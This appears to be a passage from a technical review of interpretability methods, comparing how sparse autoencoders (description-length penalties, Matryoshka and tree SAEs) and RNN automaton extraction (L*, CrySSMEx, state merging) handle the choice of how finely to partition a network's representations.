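*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) penalizes the dictionary by including in its loss the largest activation that each latent has on any input. A latent that never fires adds nothing to this penalty, and one that fires a thousand times at the same strength adds no more than one that fires once. The paper interprets the loss as a description length with three parts, for the error, the activations and the dictionary, but someone still has to set their weights.

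Measuring everything in bits doesn't settle the weights, even though every bit counts the same, because the number of bits depends on the code. Ayonrinde and colleagues encode each latent separately so that people can understand it without looking at the others. A separate code can't use the fact that exactly one colour is present. It takes 5.5 bits per input for the six parts and 4.5 bits for the nine combinations, so it favours the combinations.

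The dictionary also takes bits to describe. If each direction takes 5,376 bits, as in GPT-2, the three extra directions for combinations save as many bits as they add after about 16,000 inputs. With ten colours and ten shapes, the 80 extra directions need about 330,000 inputs to do the same. An analyst with fewer inputs would choose parts, and one with more would choose combinations, even though both were describing the same kind of data. With the ideal code, an analyst would always choose parts, because they need fewer directions and no more bits per input.

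Separate codes don't always favour combinations. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that can each be present or absent. An SAE can have a latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three latents always have a lower L0, but they don't always give a shorter description. Suppose each feature is present on 10% of inputs:

| Both features present | L0 with two latents | L0 with three | Bits with two latents | Bits with three |
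|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (unrelated features) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs (closely related features) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Unlike a penalty on active latents, description length therefore discourages an SAE from creating a latent for features that occur together only by coincidence. It still allows one for a combination that is common enough. That limit seems sensible, but it depends on how often the features occur together in the text the analyst chose.

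### Splitting a cell only when it causes a mistake

Weiss and colleagues extract automata without choosing the number of cells in advance. They start with a single cell containing every hidden state and split it only when they find evidence that it is too coarse.

Weiss and colleagues use L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: whether a particular string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, L\* also needs a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies. Running the network on a string answers the first kind of question. To answer the second, Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with another that they extract from the current partition.

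For example, take the strings without three consecutive 0s, and suppose that the strings 10 and 100 lead to hidden states in the same cell but to different states of the proposed automaton. Adding a 0 to each gives 100, which the proposed automaton accepts, and 1000, which it rejects. Weiss and colleagues run 100 and 1000 through the network. If the network also accepts 100 and rejects 1000, the cell contains two hidden states that behave differently, so they split it. If the network disagrees with the proposed automaton on either string, they give that string to L\* as a counterexample.

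Each split after the first adds just one cell. Weiss and colleagues train a classifier to draw a boundary around the hidden state that caused the conflict, so the new cell can be curved. The cells are used only to find mistakes, and the final automaton comes from the network's classifications of whole strings. Two analysts who split cells differently would therefore get the same minimal automaton if both found every counterexample they needed.

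This method worked much better than a grid on large networks. Weiss and colleagues trained 180 networks on small random automata, with state sizes from 50 to 500 in each of two layers. In every setting where the networks had learned their languages perfectly, the extracted automata matched the networks on every test string, and most extractions finished within 30 seconds. On the same networks, a grid with q = 2 often failed to produce a complete automaton in 500 seconds, even after finding up to 100,000 states. K-means did as well as the new method on some of the easier networks but was much less accurate on others.

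The analyst still has to keep the search from stopping too early. A very coarse partition and a very small proposed automaton can agree and both be wrong. Weiss and colleagues therefore made the first split much finer, cutting the hidden states along up to ten dimensions at once, and tested 100 random strings before accepting an automaton. Without these precautions, the search often stopped at its first proposal, and accuracy fell considerably. Even with them, agreement between the partition and the proposed automaton doesn't prove that either matches the network.

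The analyst also has to set a time limit, which matters most when the network's language isn't regular. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on strings of n a's followed by n b's, a language that no finite automaton can recognize. L\* produced larger and larger automata, which were correct up to n = 20 by the 400-second limit. More time would probably have produced more states, so we can learn little about the network from the automaton's size.

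Because this method describes the network instead of the intended grammar, it also finds the network's errors. One network classified email addresses perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the search quickly found strings that the network got wrong, including "25.net". Such errors were a nuisance for Omlin and Giles, who wanted to recover a grammar, but they are useful to someone who wants to know what the network does.

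### Splitting and merging by behaviour

Jacobsson's algorithm CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor) works from recorded hidden states. It begins with one cell, or machine state, that contains all of them. If the hidden states in a cell lead to different outputs, it splits the cell by output. If the outputs agree but the same symbol leads to different cells, it splits the cell by destination. It then merges cells that the recorded continuations do not distinguish. It repeats these steps until each cell has one output and each symbol leads from it to only one cell.

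Blair and Pollack had also split cells by behaviour, but their lattice of points is practical only for very small networks. Jacobsson ran CrySSMEx on a network with 1,000 state neurons and small random weights. After six rounds, CrySSMEx produced a 19-state automaton that perfectly reproduced the network's behaviour on 10,000 random inputs. With larger random weights, it sometimes found no deterministic automaton in a reasonable time.

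Jacobsson calls CrySSMEx parameter-free because the analyst doesn't set a number of cells or a random seed. But the analyst still chooses the data and decides which outputs count as different. When a network predicts symbols, the task usually determines which outputs count as different. For other systems, Jacobsson acknowledges that several choices are possible.

One of his tests shows the effect. It uses a single number s between 0 and 1, which changes at each step according to

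$$s_{t+1} = a\,s_t\,(1 - s_t)$$

The only output is whether the number went up, went down or stayed the same. At a = 3.5, the number settles into a cycle of four values, but CrySSMEx finds two states because the values alternately rise and fall. It would have found four states if the output had been the value itself.

At some higher values of a, the system is chaotic, and the splitting doesn't stop until it has accounted for all the recorded data. Jacobsson tested six such systems. Later rounds usually gave automata that predicted more steps before their first mistake, but the number of states per correctly predicted step grew exponentially. This matches Kolen's argument that smaller cells only delay the problem in a chaotic system. The analyst still has to decide when the extra accuracy no longer justifies the extra states, but can at least see how many states each improvement adds.

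Jacobsson, Frank and Federici found the same trade-off in a more practical case. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, they applied CrySSMEx to a network that predicts the next word in simple English sentences. After one round, the automaton had five states, one for each kind of word the network could predict. After a second round, it had seven, and singular and plural nouns could lead to different states. CrySSMEx stopped after 38 rounds, when the automaton was accurate but very hard to read. Jacobsson and colleagues suggest using an earlier automaton if the reader needs a clear description and a later one if the reader needs a faithful description.

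Missing data makes merging less clear-cut than minimisation. Suppose states A and B agree on every continuation in the data, and so do B and C, but A and C differ. This can happen if the data contain few continuations from B. Jacobsson's original version merged only states that were compatible with exactly the same set of states. The later version would merge all three, despite the known difference between A and C. The program's designer has already chosen between these rules for any analyst who just runs it.

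Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start with far too many states and then merge them. They collect some strings and give each prefix its own state, which produces a tree that records the network's answers. They merge two states if both accept or both reject and if the cosine similarity of their hidden states is above 1 − κ. Then they minimise the resulting automaton.

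The analyst has to set κ instead of the number of states. For the language of repetitions of 10, a κ of 0.5 merged so much that the automaton accepted only the empty string. At 0.4 the automaton was nearly minimal. At 0.01 it was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation removed. Zeng and colleagues' advice to use plenty of clusters applies here too, since making too many distinctions is safer than making too few, as long as a later step can remove the surplus.

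Merrill and Tsilivis also show how an analyst could derive κ from the network. Their argument applies when every neuron's output is close to either −1 or 1, so that rounding the hidden states leaves finitely many possibilities. For a network with 100 neurons and κ = 0.01, two merged hidden states must round to the same state if each, scaled to length 1, lies within about 0.03 of its rounded version. An analyst could measure this distance and set κ accordingly. Merrill and Tsilivis found this unnecessary because 0.01 worked well. With 300 strings, they recovered the correct automaton for six of the Tomita languages in every run and for the seventh in three runs out of five.

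They also found that continuing to train a network after it reached perfect accuracy usually reduced the number of states left after merging. Training alone seemed to bring equivalent hidden states together, which makes the exact value of κ less important.

### Making the network discrete

Another approach is to make the network discrete during training, which leaves nothing to partition. Zeng and colleagues did this in 1993 by rounding each hidden neuron's activation to one of two values at every step. A network with N hidden neurons then has at most 2^N states, and an analyst can list those that occur. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they trained the network as if it used a smooth function.

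Das and Mozer (1994) clustered the hidden states during training. They assumed that the hidden state should be one of a finite set and that any deviation was noise. At each step, they estimated which member of the set was most likely and moved the hidden state towards it. The set also adapted as the network learned.

In both cases, the designer's assumptions replace the analyst's partition. This is fine for someone who wants to learn a grammar, but it doesn't help an analyst partition a network that someone else has trained in the ordinary way. Tamkin's retrained language models have the same limitation, because their discrete codes belong to the retrained model and not necessarily to the original.

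### Why SAEs have no counterexamples

An SAE could also add detail only where it is needed, and SAE training already does this to some extent. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for latents that had stopped firing and reset them to match activation vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly. This moves latents to where they might help but doesn't change how many there are.

Choosing the total this way would require the analyst to know when to stop. An automaton and a network either agree on a string or don't, so one disagreement proves that something is wrong. But an SAE's reconstruction is nearly always slightly wrong, so the analyst has to decide how large an error justifies another latent. A large error also doesn't show what kind of latent is missing, because a new latent for "blue square" could reduce it as much as better latents for "blue" and "square".

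### Several levels at once

Analysts can avoid choosing one level of detail by keeping several. CrySSMEx produces a series of automata, from coarse to fine. Among SAEs, the best-known example is the Matryoshka SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one SAE whose latents form nested groups. The first group must reconstruct the activations on its own, the first two groups must do so together, and so on up to the full dictionary.

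This discourages absorption. Suppose the first group has a latent for "starts with S" but none for the word "short", and the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1. If the "starts with S" latent fires on "short", the first group's reconstruction lacks only the word's own direction, so its squared error is 1. If the latent doesn't fire because a later latent supplies both directions, the first group's squared error is 2. An ordinary SAE has no such penalty when the broad latent fails to fire.

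The paper tested this on artificial data in which some features occur only with others. An ordinary SAE still showed absorption even though it had the correct dictionary size, with exactly as many latents as there were features. A Matryoshka SAE of the same size recovered the features.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs showed substantially less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs in SAEBench. Their scores also improved or stayed stable as the dictionary grew, so the choice of total size may matter less. They also did well at removing spurious correlations, but this is weak evidence because Chanin found the test unreliable. The paper adds that Matryoshka training doesn't fully solve these problems.

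The analyst also has to choose the sizes of the nested groups, and this choice affects which latents have to be broad. A latent in a group of 500 has to be useful without the rest of the dictionary, whereas one that first appears in a group of 30,000 can be much more specialised.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C²R* that Matryoshka SAEs also lose some reconstruction quality. They propose to keep broad latents intact by calculating the penalty across a batch of inputs, rather than separately for each input as is usual. For each latent, they take the square root of the sum of its squared activations in the batch, then add the results for pairs of similar latents.

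Suppose a broad feature is present in all 100 inputs of a batch and a narrow one in four of them, both at strength 1 and with perpendicular directions:

| | Both latents intact | Narrow latent absorbs the broad one |
|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty | 100 + 4 = 104 | 96 + 5.7 = 101.7 |
| Penalty across the batch | 10 + 2 = 12 | 9.8 + 2.8 = 12.6 |

The usual penalty is lower with absorption, while the penalty across the batch is lower with the intact latents. The batch result depends on the broad feature often occurring without the narrow one. If the narrow feature were present in 64 of the 100 inputs, the batch penalty would be 18 for the intact latents and 17.3 with absorption. Jin and colleagues found that the condition for their guarantee held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they examined. Their full method multiplies each pair's penalty by the squared similarity of the two directions,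 so that unrelated latents don't affect each other.

Other researchers build the hierarchy into the SAE. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this can shorten the description. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits per input. Encoding whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird takes 1.5 bits. A penalty on active latents would favour the separate latents, because a bird activates one latent under that scheme and two under the hierarchy.

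The difficulty is deciding which latents belong together. A common test treats a broad latent as the parent of a narrow one if the narrow one fires only when the broad one does. *Tree SAE* (Cao et al., 2026) shows that this test often pairs unrelated concepts. For instance, a latent that fires on nearly every token would pass as the parent of almost any other latent. *Tree SAE* adds a condition on how parent and child contribute to the reconstruction, and reports that the resulting SAEs learn hierarchical pairs significantly better than existing ones while remaining competitive on several benchmarks.

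The trees that Ayonrinde and colleagues describe also impose a structure of their own, because each latent can have only one parent. "Bird" fits under "animal", but "blue square" could go under "blue" or "square". If colours and shapes are equally common, description length gives no reason to prefer either.
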